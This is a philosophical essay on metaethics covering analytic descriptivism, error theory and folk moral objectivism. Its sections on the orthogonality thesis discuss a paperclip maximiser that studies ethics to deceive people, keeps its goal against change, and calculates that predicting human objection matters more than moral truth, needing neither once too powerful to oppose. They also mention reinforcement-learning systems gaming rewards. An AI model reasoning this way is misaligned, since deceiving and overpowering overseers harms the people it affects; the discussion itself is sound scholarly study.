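Suppose that "wrong" picks out reducing overall happiness, as in the small theory with four clauses. Caligula's tortures are then wrong, whatever he wants. Whether he has a reason to stop depends on a separate theory of reasons. If Williams is correct, Caligula has none, but if Smith's argument from agency works, he has a reason not to interfere with his victims. Both theories are compatible with this definition of "wrong" and describe reasons in natural terms, so a descriptivist can adopt either without bringing in anything she was trying to reduce. If she accepts Williams's theory, she can say that Caligula is alienated from morality but not from what he has most reason to do.

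The answer changes if mature folk morality includes the clause that every rational agent has a reason not to do what is wrong. Reducing happiness would then fit the place of "wrong" perfectly only if every rational agent had a reason not to reduce happiness. It sounds odd to say that an act is wrong but there is no reason not to do it, which suggests that many people accept such a clause. But Jackson and Pettit require only a near enough fit, and people who think that Caligula has no reason to stop torturing don't usually conclude that his tortures are all right. This is some evidence that folk morality could do without the clause.

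Smith's definition in *The Moral Problem* leaves no such flexibility, because it makes convergence part of what "right" means. On that definition, no fully rational agent could be indifferent to what is right. But if even one coherent Caligula is possible, then kindness is not right and torture is not wrong. An analytic descriptivist should leave convergence out of the definition if they are more confident that torture is wrong than that all possible rational minds would agree about it.

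## Agents that have no use for moral truths

Caligula may know perfectly well that his tortures are wrong. But an agent could also be indifferent at an earlier stage, and never work out which acts are wrong because it has no use for the answer. That is different from being unable to work it out, and from working it out and not caring. Some examples help to keep these apart:

| Agent | Could it work out what is right? | Does it? | Does the answer motivate it, or would it? |
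|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn baby | No | No | No |
| A kind man who never asks who made his cheap clothes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent that wants only paperclips and works alone | Yes | No | No |
| An agent that wants only paperclips and studies ethics in order to deceive people | Yes | Yes | No |
| A conscientious judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The deceiver in the table may be excellent at ethics and still behave terribly. So a very intelligent mind may not behave better than humans just because it is better at ethics, as people who expect it to be good often argue. The man with the cheap clothes has the opposite problem, because he hasn't thought about the ethics of buying them but would shop differently if he did.

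### Heaps of 91 pebbles

Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) is about a species whose members agree that nothing matters more than building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, but can't say what makes a heap correct. Their early heaps had 23 or 29 pebbles. Then a leader called Biko proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and it took centuries for educated opinion to turn against him. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, which persuaded even the philosopher's own country to stop building heaps of 1,957.

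The correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles. Biko's heap fails because 91 is 7 × 13, and the philosopher used two heaps to show that 1,957 is 19 × 103. Yudkowsky never mentions primes in the story, and one reader commented that he had not noticed them until another reader brought them up. He could easily have worked out the rule, but he had no reason to because he had no pebbles to sort.

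The sorters' word "correct" works the way analytic descriptivists think "right" does. One can say what it means without using it, although the sorters have used it for thousands of years without finding a definition. Some of their philosophers, the Heap Relativists, hold that opinions about heaps have merely drifted over time. They are mistaken, because a heap of 91 pebbles is incorrect whatever the sorters' opinions, as 91 is not a prime number.

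The other sorters make a different mistake, about the artificial intelligences they are about to build. If Biko had built a machine to make heaps of 91, it would certainly have noticed that 91 is not prime, but it would have had no reason to change its goal. The sorters think it would eventually have seen the error and switched to something sensible, such as 101. They assume that any sufficiently intelligent mind would see which heaps are correct and build those, because their nearest animal relatives manage only heaps of 2 or 3, with an occasional 9, and fish build no heaps at all.

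A moral rationalist can answer that suffering gives reasons to act and heaps of pebbles don't. The parable doesn't refute this answer, because it shows only how some facts could matter enormously to one kind of mind and not at all to another. Yudkowsky needs a further argument to show that moral facts are like that.

### The paperclip maximiser

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can pursue any kind of goal. The usual example is an agent that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* supports the claim by supposing that aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. We would also remember to eat and do any research that might lead to better factories. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make the same calculations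 without the payment.

The weak form of the thesis is that some possible agent pursues this goal. The strong form adds that the agent needs no special defect or complication, so its only difficulties are those of making paperclips. The thesis does not cover impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

The agent also has a reason to keep its goal. If it changed itself to promote the welfare of living things, there would be fewer paperclips, so the change would be bad by its present standard. For a similar reason, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people.

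Arbital recommends thinking of this agent as answering only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce. The agent never asks whether anything is right or justified. If it takes a person apart for her atoms, it does so because it has found, perhaps correctly, that this leads to more paperclips, and not because it denies that her life has value. So it neither disagrees with us nor makes a mistake. It is natural to think of the agent instead as having rival values, ranking outcomes by paperclips where we rank them by how good they are, but this raises the question of why such a brilliant mind can't see that our values are better justified.

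This relies on a weak version of Hume's point about "is" and "ought", that people can settle many factual questions without settling any evaluative ones. Analytic descriptivists need to put the point differently, because they think "is this act right?" is also a factual question. On their view, the agent has left out one of the many factual questions it could ask, and it can do so because it has no use for the answer.

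### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists can measure this. According to *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020), Howard was the first to calculate the economic gain from a piece of information, and Russell and Wefald later developed a framework for putting values on computations. The basic idea is simple:

value of an answer = expected utility of choosing with the answer − expected utility of choosing without it

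To write this as a formula, let s stand for a possible answer, p(s) for its probability, and U(a, s) for the expected utility of act a if s is the answer. Then:

V = Σₛ p(s) · maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · U(a, s)

In the first part, the agent learns the answer and then picks the best act. In the second, it has to pick one act before it knows the answer.

Suppose the paperclip maximiser's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. It has two plans, A and B, and thinks there is an even chance that people will oppose plan A.

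| | People do not object | People object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Plan B | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Best plan if the agent knows in advance | 100 | 70 | 85 |

Without further information, the agent chooses plan B and makes 70 paperclips. If it could first find out whether people will object, it would choose plan A when they won't and plan B when they will. It would then make 85 paperclips on average, so the information is worth 15 paperclips.

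Suppose the agent could instead find out whether plan A is morally right, and that the answer would not affect its estimate of how people will react. Plan A would still have an expected yield of 60 and plan B one of 70. The agent would choose plan B whatever it learned, so the answer is worth nothing to it. If working out the answer used up materials for three paperclips, the agent could expect 67 paperclips instead of 70. Under the theory in *Learning to select computations* (2017), an agent should stop thinking and act once no further computation is worth the resources it would use.

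People often oppose plans because they are wrong, so the moral truth is evidence about how they will react, but this evidence may be too weak to be of any use to the agent. Suppose plan A is equally likely to be right or wrong, and has a 60% chance of going unopposed if it is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong. Learning that it is right would raise its expected yield only to 68, so the agent would still choose plan B, which yields 70. If the chances were 75% and 25%, plan A's expected yield would be 80 if it is right and 40 if it is wrong. An agent that knew which was true would choose plan A if it is right and plan B if it is wrong, for an average yield of 75, which is 5 more than it would get without knowing.

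Finding out directly whether people will object is worth three times as much to the agent as learning the moral truth, and once it knows whether they will object, the moral truth adds nothing. So it has good reason to study what people *believe* is right, which may be quite different from what is right. In a society that accepts slavery, for example, it might learn that nobody with power will object to forced labour, and it would then need no further information about slavery.

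Jackson's and Yudkowsky's theories make moral truth a little more useful than this suggests. If rightness depends on what people would think after long reflection, an agent whose plans take centuries has some reason to estimate what they would conclude. But it needs to predict what people will actually believe, including any conclusions they reach for bad reasons. It would no longer need even that prediction if it became too powerful for anyone to oppose.

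Whether moral truths are useless depends on an agent's circumstances as well as its aims. Someone could make them useful to a paperclip maximiser by giving it paperclips for correct answers. The maximiser might also work some of them out by accident, because no agent can calculate in advance how useful the answer to every question will be. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes finding the best sequence of computations as intractable, a point it attributes to Russell and Wefald, and adds that an agent that tried to solve this problem perfectly could do worse than one that didn't try. A curious agent might work out what is right just because it likes knowing things.

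### Some minds or most minds

The arguments for orthogonality support the claim that at least one possible mind would be indifferent to morality, but they don't show that most would be. One of them appeals to the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to write down the design of a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible designs, each of which is a chance for a claim such as "some mind wants only paperclips" to be true. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky likewise concludes that at least one possible mind works differently.

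The proportion of possible minds that are indifferent depends on how we measure sets of minds. The same problem arises with the positive whole numbers. In their usual order, about half the numbers in any long stretch are even. But we could also list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. This list still includes every number once, but only about a third of the numbers in any long stretch are even.

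We could measure how common a kind of mind is by counting every possible computer program equally, although nearly all programs are gibberish and the result would depend on the programming language. We could instead count only the minds that natural selection tends to produce, many of which could be social animals with some concern for each other, or the minds that engineers are likely to build. None of these is obviously the right measure, so defenders of indifference should claim only that some possible rational agents have no use for moral truths. That claim is enough to refute the view that every rational agent must care about moral truths.

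The large number of possible minds is not enough to support even the claim about some minds. Arbital admits that the same argument would show that some minds believe 2 + 2 = 5, and those minds might be weak or defective. The example of the aliens' payment is better evidence because it suggests that an agent could want paperclips without being any worse at thinking.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented on the article that 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high. He thought, for instance, that systems which simply want to expand their own influence might have a fundamental advantage over others. But he expected that if orthogonality failed, it would be more likely to fail for human values than for a goal like making paperclips, so his doubts don't support the idea that intelligence leads to morality.

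Existing machines also provide some evidence. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* points out that engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to increase almost any numerical reward, provided the rewards are not too rare. Some systems have learned to collect points in a video game by going round in circles indefinitely instead of playing as intended. If a system's goals are patterns in its behaviour, the reward largely determines them. Dung leaves open whether engineers would have the same freedom with a system that could handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

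### Universalist internalism

The paperclip maximiser is a direct counterexample to universalist internalism, the view that what is right must move any mind that understands it. This is a much stronger view than motivational internalism, which concerns only agents that make moral judgements. Arbital lists six ways to deal with the conflict:

1. Suspect a hidden flaw in the reasoning about the paperclip maximiser.
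2. Deny that it is intelligent, even if it can build Dyson spheres, huge structures that capture the energy of a star.
3. Deny that it truly understands rightness, even if it can predict everything people will say and think about it.
4. Hold that it must have some defect that makes it less capable than other minds.
5. Conclude that nothing is right, because nothing is compelling to every mind.
6. Give up universalist internalism.

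Nobody has found a hidden or crippling flaw in agents that have no use for moral truths, though finding one would be important. Researchers have produced formal designs for agents that would pursue any goal they were given, but the designs need unrealistic amounts of computing power. A critic would have to show that such agents could be made efficient only if their goals were morally good. This is possible, but there seems to be no reason to expect it.

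Denying that the agent is intelligent does not make it less capable. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky complains about people who say that anything that thinks differently from them is "by definition" not a mind. For some philosophers, an agent must also have reasonable ends to count as intelligent or rational. According to Arbital, such a definition does not change what a paperclip maximiser can do.

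That reply is enough to predict the agent's behaviour, but it does not settle whether a *rational* agent could be indifferent to morality, because on the richer notion the answer may be no. Defenders of indifference should therefore define "rational" as having beliefs that fit the evidence, making valid inferences and choosing effective means to one's ends. Philosophers who prefer the richer notion then have to say which ends are reasonable. If they count moral ends as reasonable by definition, every rational agent trivially cares about morality, but they still have to show that the paperclip maximiser has a reason to become rational in their sense.

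The proposal that the agent doesn't truly understand rightness is closer to what motivational internalists say about Patrick. Häggström used internalism to argue that a superintelligence, a mind vastly more capable than ours, would have to be moral. If there are knowable objective moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and if moral judgements necessarily motivate, it would be motivated to act on them. The premises are fairly popular. Dung notes that in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey about 65% of metaethicists favoured moral realism and 41% internalism, though realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists.

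Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what a powerful machine would do. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips without hesitation. A strong internalist must deny that the machine sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but she can accept that such a machine is possible.

Concluding that nothing is right is more consistent than Arbital allows. The article calls this response self-undermining because a paperclip maximiser does not care whether its own goal is compelling to everyone. But someone who thinks that nothing is right because nothing is compelling to everyone is making a claim about what "right" means, and that claim could be true even if the paperclip maximiser had no interest in it. A better objection is that the response gives up every moral truth to keep one doubtful principle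 about them.

Giving up universalist internalism does much less damage, at least to Jackson and Pettit's view. Their output clauses describe how moral beliefs generally affect people, so a paperclip maximiser is not a counterexample.

### Whether great intelligence would lead to good aims

Some realists think that it is too quick to dismiss the link between intelligence and morality. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* presents the following argument:

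1. Some things are objectively worth pursuing, such as pleasure, and paperclips are not among them.
2. A mind far more intelligent than any human being would find this out.
3. If it were fully rational, it would then pursue what is worth pursuing.

The post gives moral realism a probability of about 85% and the orthogonality thesis a probability near 50%. It accepts that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, but replies that we can also imagine a creationist who reasons brilliantly about everything except evolution, and we would still expect a very intelligent machine to accept evolution. This is a fair warning against relying on what we can imagine. But the comparison fails because the creationist has a false belief that he could correct by looking at the evidence, while a paperclip maximiser need not have any false beliefs.

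There are better arguments for the second step. One is that a mind that reasons well in general should also reason well about morality. According to the post, the language model GPT-4 could already discuss morality as coherently as other subjects. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Dung readily accepts that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world. But the orthogonality thesis is about an agent's goals, and ability in ethics is not a goal. A superintelligence that wants only paperclips has no motive to apply its ethical conclusions to itself.

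The third step is therefore the crucial one. The post defends it by saying that human beings have overcome many of their evolved desires by reflecting on them, and that someone who wanted only paperclips would see that pleasure was better once she had felt it. Dung compares an agent's final goal to the human drives for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. The comparison is not quite convincing, since hunger strikers do decide to stop eating, but they do so for the sake of something else they care about. Someone who overcomes her disgust at foreigners may likewise do so because she values fairness. The paperclip maximiser has no other concern that could lead it to question its goal.

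The post's answer would be that a rational agent doesn't need a second concern, because the man who is indifferent to his agony on future Tuesdays is irrational whatever he wants. As with Caligula, the post would need a further argument to show that an agent that ignores everyone's interests is also irrational. The post appeals to Parfit's view that the distinction between oneself and others is arbitrary, but a paperclip maximiser doesn't favour itself over others. It values both only as a means to more paperclips.

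Besides moral realism, the third step requires moral rationalism and the assumption that a fully rational agent acts on the reasons it recognises. This is a reason to distinguish versions of realism by their implications for AI, as *Moral realism and AI alignment* does.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom the post quotes, is more cautious. He grants that a machine could master moral philosophy and never use it to question its own goal, but denies that this is trivial. He may be right that many intelligent minds would question their goals, but the claim about indifference requires only that some would not.

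### The comparison with arithmetic

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* also argues that if an agent can discover mathematical facts, it can discover moral facts too. Mathematical facts are not natural facts that an agent could observe, but it could hardly take over the world without knowing calculus.

A rational agent can probably work out moral truths, but it may have no reason to. Mathematics, by contrast, is useful to agents with almost any goal. If a paperclip maximiser thinks that 2 + 2 = 5, it might order two coils of wire for each of two machines, plan to use five, and run out. An agent that wanted to cure diseases would run into the same kind of trouble. A paperclip maximiser that never asks what is right has no such problem, as long as it can predict how people will behave.

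Arbital draws a related contrast between beliefs and preferences. Someone who thinks the sky is probably green but might be blue has a reason to look up, because she wants her beliefs to be accurate. No observation would similarly correct a paperclip maximiser's preference for paperclips. The maximiser expects that making this preference depend on some observation would lead to fewer paperclips.

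The comparison with arithmetic still helps moral realists answer the objection that moral realism is false because no moral argument would persuade every possible mind. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that Yudkowsky meant this limit on persuasion to apply to mathematics and science as well. For any proof, some possible mind would reject it, yet nobody concludes that there are no mathematical truths. So a moral claim can also be true even if some minds would never accept it. But a mind that rejects simple arithmetic will usually be bad at getting what it wants, while one that ignores morality may be very good at it.

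Most of arithmetic is useless to most agents. A paperclip maximiser has to count coils of wire, but it may never need to know whether 1,957 is prime. The answer is the same whether or not anyone needs it. Moral truths could be like this, so their uselessness to some agents is no evidence against them. But a realist can't use arithmetic to show that an agent that ignores moral truths must be irrational, because nobody thinks it irrational to leave a sum undone when the answer would make no difference.

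## Whether morality claims an authority that nothing has

Leaving a sum undone breaks no rule of reason, but many people think that ignoring a moral requirement does. Error theorists think these people are right about what moral words mean and wrong about the world. They accept the case for truth-aptness, and most of them accept the case for the indifferent agent too. Their argument runs as follows:

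1. An act is wrong only if every rational agent has a reason not to do it, whatever that agent wants.
2. There are no reasons that bind every rational agent in this way.
3. So no act is wrong.

For an error theorist, Caligula and the paperclip maximiser are evidence for the second premise.

### Tapu and phlogiston

A whole community can use a word every day without once applying it correctly. Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, gives one example from the South Pacific, where European explorers found the islanders describing certain acts and objects as "tapu". Tapu was supposed to be a kind of uncleanliness that people could catch by contact, pass on to others and remove by rituals, usually washing, so the word meant more than "morally forbidden". The islanders agreed about what was tapu, and the word may have served them well, but nothing was tapu because nothing has that kind of uncleanliness.

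European chemists made a similar mistake about phlogiston. They thought it was a substance that combustible things contained and gave off as they burned, and that soot was almost entirely phlogiston. They could even point to a flame and say that phlogiston was escaping. When Antoine Lavoisier introduced the concept of oxygen, they could not reply that they had meant oxygen by "phlogiston" all along, because too much of what they had said about phlogiston was false of oxygen.

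Joyce calls a belief "non-negotiable" if people who gave it up would no longer be talking about the same thing. His test is to suppose we meet people who explain burning by something they call "schmogiston", but who deny that burning things give it off. If that denial alone would stop us translating "schmogiston" as "phlogiston", then the belief that burning things give off phlogiston is non-negotiable. In some cases, we would refuse the translation only if they rejected all three of the chemists' beliefs. Joyce doesn't claim the test is easy to apply. It relies on judgements about imaginary languages, so Dowell's doubts about Moral Twin Earth apply here too.

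Error theorists do not have to say that every sentence containing a moral word is false. "Stahl believed in phlogiston" is true even though phlogiston does not exist, and if nothing is morally wrong, "stealing is not morally wrong" is also true. People would normally infer that stealing is permissible. Townend (2020), in *Evaluative Realism and the Argument from Queerness*, follows Charles Pigden in rejecting that inference for the error theorist, since permissibility is also a moral property and, according to the error theory, nothing has moral properties. Stealing is then neither wrong nor permissible, much as a stone is neither honest nor dishonest.

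### Mackie's argument from queerness

The philosopher J. L. Mackie introduced the name "error theory" and defended the view in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). As Joyce explains, Mackie thought that to call something good is always to say that it satisfies some requirement. A good chess move satisfies the requirements of a player who wants to win, and a good car satisfies those of a driver. Morally good acts are supposed to satisfy requirements that nobody has imposed. Mackie called these "objective prescriptions" and thought there were none.

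His argument from queerness supports this conclusion. Townend divides the argument into two claims. The first is that we can explain everyone's moral thoughts, feelings and behaviour without supposing there are any moral facts. The second is that moral facts would be so unlike everything else that we should not believe in them without good reason. Critics have found four things about moral facts strange: how people could know them, how they could motivate people, why they would supervene on natural facts, and how they could give people reasons of a special kind. Townend thinks only the arguments about supervenience and special reasons succeed.

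Most of this is harmless to analytic descriptivists. If wrongness is something like reducing overall happiness, people can find out which acts are wrong by ordinary observation, and it is no surprise that two acts with the same effects on happiness are morally alike. The property is familiar, but it would be strange if it gave Caligula a reason to stop torturing people regardless of what he wanted. So the argument from queerness threatens analytic descriptivists only if a property can't count as wrongness unless it gives everyone such a reason.

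Townend's own solution is to keep good and bad but give up right and wrong. A famine would still be bad and ending it would be good, and such judgments, together with facts about human psychology, could guide what people do. But no act would be strictly obligatory or forbidden, so the solution loses the claim that breaking a promise for fun is wrong.

### What kind of authority?

Mackie's phrase "objective prescriptions" is vague, and Joyce considers two ways of making it precise. The first is that morality might be committed to motivational internalism, and internalism might be false. Joyce thinks it is false, and he uses villains as counterexamples because we can always doubt that an unmoved person like Patrick is really making a moral judgement. Aaron, in Shakespeare's *Titus Andronicus*, says as he faces death that if he ever did a good deed he repents it. To explain why someone pursues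 evil for its own sake, we have to suppose that he judges it to be evil. But Joyce doubts that morality is committed to internalism, so he does not base his error theory on this argument.

He bases it on reasons instead. Prinzing's *Metaethical Revisionism* retells his example of Celadus, a man whom kidnappers force to fight as a gladiator. The rules of combat forbid Celadus to throw sand in his opponent's eyes, but doing so is his only hope of survival. The rules apply to him, yet he has no real reason to follow them. Joyce thinks we would never say the same of a murderer who stands to gain by killing. We think that moral rules bind the murderer whether or not he accepts them. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the rest of the argument is that all reasons for action depend on the agent's interests and desires, so there are no reasons of the kind that morality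 is supposed to provide.

People probably react differently to Celadus and the murderer, but this may reflect what they care about rather than what "wrong" means. Most of us care about murder victims and don't care whether gladiators fight by the rules. So we would treat the two sets of rules differently even if "wrong" implied nothing about the murderer's reasons. A better example would be a rule we care about deeply that clearly gives some people no reason to obey it, but such examples are hard to find outside morality.

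Joyce later came to think that morality claims not only reasons independent of desire but also a "practical oomph" that may resist all analysis. Jonas Olson makes this idea more definite. He holds that moral facts count in favour of acts in an irreducibly normative way, which means that nobody could explain in non-normative terms what this "counting in favour" consists in. If Michael Smith derived reasons for everyone from the nature of agency, Joyce's original argument would fail. Olson could still object that Smith had explained these reasons in natural terms, so they were not the kind that morality claims to provide.

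If Olson is right about what "wrong" means, no descriptive definition of it can be correct. But his claim is harder to believe about ordinary speakers. A shopkeeper may well think that a murderer has a reason to stop, no matter what he wants, but she is unlikely to have an opinion about whether philosophers can analyse reasons. As Prinzing explains, error theorists reply that her way of talking commits her to the claim without her knowing it, much as someone who trusts a chair because it has always held them is committed to learning from past experience. The comparison is not very convincing, because trusting the chair would make no sense if the past were no guide to the future, whereas condemning murder makes sense whether or not reasons can be analysed.

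Kalf (2013), in *Moral Error Theory*, looks for a better way to tie moral claims to this kind of authority. He considers several relations between the two, including these:

- Conceptual entailment: "this is a mare" implies "this is female", and anyone who understands the words can see this.
- Presupposition: "the present king of France is wise" takes it for granted that France has a king.
- Metaphysical entailment: whatever is water must contain hydrogen, although nobody could learn this from the word "water".

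Kalf thinks conceptual entailment is highly problematic and presupposition is more workable, but he recommends metaphysical entailment. An error theorist who follows him does not have to show that categorical authority is part of what ordinary speakers mean by "wrong". Kalf then argues that several other kinds of norm have a respectable basis in nature, but the categorical authority of morality has none.

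This argument threatens Jackson and Pettit less than the older ones do. As with water, to find out what wrongness entails, we must first find out what fills the "wrong" role in folk morality. If it is reducing overall happiness, then wrongness entails only what reducing overall happiness entails, and that may not include any authority over Caligula. To refute Jackson and Pettit's realism, an error theorist has to show that authority belongs to the role itself. Authority would then be part of what "wrong" means, which is the sort of claim Kalf hoped to avoid.

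### A clause that nothing satisfies

Jackson and Pettit agree that their definition does not guarantee that anything is right or wrong. Something is right or wrong only if some properties fit mature folk morality well enough, and whether they do depends on what its clauses require. In the small four-clause theory, increasing overall happiness could fill the "right" place. The table shows what happens if we replace the clause about motivation with a stronger one.

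| Clause | Does increasing overall happiness satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| People who believe that an act is right tend to do it | Yes, because most people care about happiness to some extent |
| Anyone who believes that an act is right wants it done | No, because Caligula can believe that an act will increase happiness without wanting it done |
| Every rational agent has a reason to do what is right | Only if every rational agent has a reason to increase happiness |

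No other descriptive property seems to do better on the clause in the second row, because somebody could apparently believe that an act has the property and not care. So anyone who insists on this clause, like the philosopher whom Jackson and Pettit imagine, will conclude that nothing is right, and a follower of Hume may add that nothing *could* be. The clause in the third row leads to the same result if Williams is correct about reasons. Moral functionalism is therefore neutral between realism and error theory until someone decides which clauses are indispensable.

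Jackson and Pettit think it is a mistake to insist on such clauses, because they find it hard to believe that words as useful as moral words apply to nothing. They compare moral words with "belief" and "desire". Neuroscientists may refine our everyday ideas about the mind, but they are very unlikely to discover that nobody believes or wants anything.

A word's usefulness is weaker evidence than this suggests, because "tapu" may have been useful too. Suppose the islanders treated corpses as tapu, and people who washed after touching one were less likely to fall ill. The things they avoided would have had an important property in common, such as carrying disease. That property would have been worth having a word for, but it would not follow that "tapu" already meant it. Jackson and Pettit need a further reason to think that moral words still apply when nothing fits everything people believe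 about morality.

### Revising a concept or giving it up

Another of their reasons is that people often keep a word after giving up a belief that seemed essential to it, as physicists kept the word "atom" after splitting the atom.

Lewis's method of definition allows for this, because the things a theory describes need not fit it exactly. He thought the same about value. Perhaps nothing deserves the name perfectly, but something may deserve it well enough. Joyce accepts the general point and shows that it makes no difference where we allow for the inexactness. If a theory makes three claims about phlogiston, we can say that phlogiston exists as long as something satisfies any two of them, or we can first rewrite the theory so that it requires only two of the three. So Joyce and Lewis do not really disagree about method, and the important question is how much weight to give the clause about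 authority.

Some clauses matter more than others, so counting them will not settle this. Prinzing points out that someone can deny that witches have warts and ride on brooms and still be talking about witches, but not if she denies that they have supernatural powers. One sign of a belief's importance is how much else depends on it. People hunted witches because they thought witches did harm by magic, and without that belief they would have had no reason to hunt them. By contrast, very little of chemistry depended on the belief that atoms could not be split.

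The authority of morality looks like the indivisibility of atoms, which people stopped believing in while still believing in atoms. Most people who object to torture object to what it does to the victims, and that is just as bad if the torturer has no reason to stop. If Caligula has no such reason, they would have to stop telling him that he does, and perhaps stop blaming him in the full sense. But they could go on condemning torture, preventing it and teaching their children not to be cruel, for the same reasons as before.

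Prinzing imagines a man called Ivan who believes that God's commands determine what is right and wrong. When Ivan becomes an atheist, he concludes at first that there are no moral facts. But he still cares how people behave, and he notices that most of his moral opinions make sense without God. He decides that some things are right or wrong after all, and that his mistake was about what morality depends on. Plenty of real people have lost their faith and still think that cruelty is wrong. Prinzing contrasts Ivan with someone who stops believing in a creator and then changes the subject by "revising" the concept of God so that God still exists.

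Joyce answers that a revised concept is a different concept if people could not use it for most of the purposes that the old one served. He suggests that people use moral language to justify punishment, support feelings of guilt and resist temptation, and he thinks that a morality without real authority would be too weak for many of these uses. He may be partly right about temptation. A woman about to steal a coat may stop if she thinks that she *must* not, when the thought that she might regret it would not have stopped her. Guilt seems to depend less on authority, since someone who has hurt a friend can feel terrible about it just because she cares about the friend. Joyce says that this is largely an empirical question, and that without an answer the debate is at a "stalemate".

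Mackie kept using moral language after arguing that all moral claims are false, and spent the rest of his book discussing how people should live. Jackson and Pettit think he could do so only because he assumed that some properties come close enough to filling the moral roles. Prinzing thinks that Mackie wanted to reform moral concepts, and cites an earlier book in which Mackie wrote that ethics needed "conceptual reform, rather than mere analysis". Prinzing's explanation fits Mackie's words better, because if Mackie had thought that coming close was enough, he would have had no reason to call moral claims false.

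Kalf recommends something similar, which he calls "revolutionary cognitivism". He thinks we should keep using moral language and fully believe what we say, but stop thinking of morality as having such robust authority. An error theorist who follows this advice will say, after the reform, that breaking a promise for fun is wrong, and will mean it. She then disagrees with Jackson and Pettit mainly about whether people who say the same thing today are right.

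### Warmth and moving particles

Yudkowsky defends revision with a different analogy. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he imagines that people value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm whether or not anyone feels it. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing moving particles gives nobody a cosy feeling, so some people despair and say that heat never existed. Yudkowsky thinks they should realise that heat was made of moving particles all along, just as a sock is still a sock after someone learns that it is made of woven threads.

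He adds that the despairing people who say there is no heat are not reporting a scientific discovery, since everyone agrees about the particles. They mean that we should not care about heat unless it is one of the basic ingredients of the universe, and nobody has to accept that. Likewise, he thinks, someone who learns that rightness is the output of a complicated function need not conclude that nothing is right.

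This is a good answer to people who think that moral facts must be basic features of reality, but a weaker one to Joyce. Moving particles do everything that heat was supposed to do, such as melting ice and passing from hotter things to cooler ones. If Yudkowsky is right about the paperclip maximiser, however, rightness gives some agents no reason to act, though people may have expected it to give every agent one. Another of his examples is closer to the moral case. When people learned that the Sun did not go round the Earth, they did not conclude that there was no Sun.

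Yudkowsky admits that consistency alone does not require anyone to keep a concept. A person who stopped caring about warmth would be as consistent as one who went on valuing it under its new description. He appeals to people who have not yet made up their minds, and argues that they *should* keep their values where they can. He acknowledges that this uses the word "should" to defend keeping that word. The circularity is harmless if he only wants to show that people who keep the concept can approve of having kept it, but the argument will not persuade an error theorist who has given the concept up.

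He also denies that people start out expecting morality to have authority over every mind. Many find the idea attractive once they hear of it, but a hunter-gatherer who has never discussed metaethics has no commitment either way. Researchers could find out whether he is right about ordinary people.

### What ordinary people think

As with the surveys about motivation, the answer matters particularly to Jackson and Pettit. Psychologists have mostly studied whether people think moral claims are objective, which roughly means true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. Goodwin and Darley reported three experiments on this in *The psychology of meta-ethics* (2008). In one task, participants said whether statements, such as that giving much of one's income to charity anonymously is morally good, were true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". Goodwin and Darley counted "true" and "false" as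 signs of belief in objective morality. People treated moral claims as more objective than claims about taste or convention, and almost as objective as scientific ones, though their answers varied a good deal from issue to issue. Beebe and Sackris found much the same in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016), and also found that younger participants thought morality less objective than older ones did.

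Critics soon questioned the measurements. Someone who thinks morality depends on her culture can still call a moral statement true, and Goodwin and Darley would have counted her as believing in objective morality. James Beebe also reports that Goodwin and Darley found in 2012 that people rated a moral claim as more objective if they thought others agreed with it. Participants may therefore have been partly reporting how controversial each claim was. Pölzler argues that four of the early studies, correctly interpreted, show that most people regard some moral issues as objective and others as not. Moss and colleagues (2025) say that recent research suggests the same.

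Pölzler and Wright designed their survey to avoid these problems. They first explained the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about the nature of morality, and checked twice that participants had understood it. Participants then did several tasks that offered a wide choice of views. In one, they chose whether morality is most like science or mathematics, religion, social convention, personal taste, superstition, or exclamations such as "Yeah!". About 75% favoured answers that imply there are no objective moral truths. Many thought the truth of a moral claim depends on both their own beliefs and their culture's.

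This measurement is much more careful, but it also has limits. The participants all lived in the United States, and many were students. People who choose a theory of morality a few minutes after a lesson on the subject may also be forming an opinion on the spot. Their choice may not match how they use the word "wrong", as in Robinson's example of someone who calls morality relative and then condemns a thief.

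The results also depend on the kind of disagreement participants imagine, as Sarkissian and colleagues found when they asked about extraterrestrials. In *Folk moral objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) changed the design of such experiments, including by varying whether the alien could understand the harmful act, and found high rates of objectivism. So some of the apparent relativism about aliens may come from participants' doubts about whether the aliens understand what they are judging.

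Even if the psychologists agreed about objectivity, they would not have shown whether universal authority is part of what moral words mean. Someone can think that Caligula's tortures are wrong whatever anyone believes, and also that Caligula has no reason to stop. Prinzing complains that several early researchers cited Mackie as if they were testing his claim about authority, when they were asking whether moral truths are the same for everyone. He knew of only one study of whether people think that moral reasons depend on desires, and it was unpublished.

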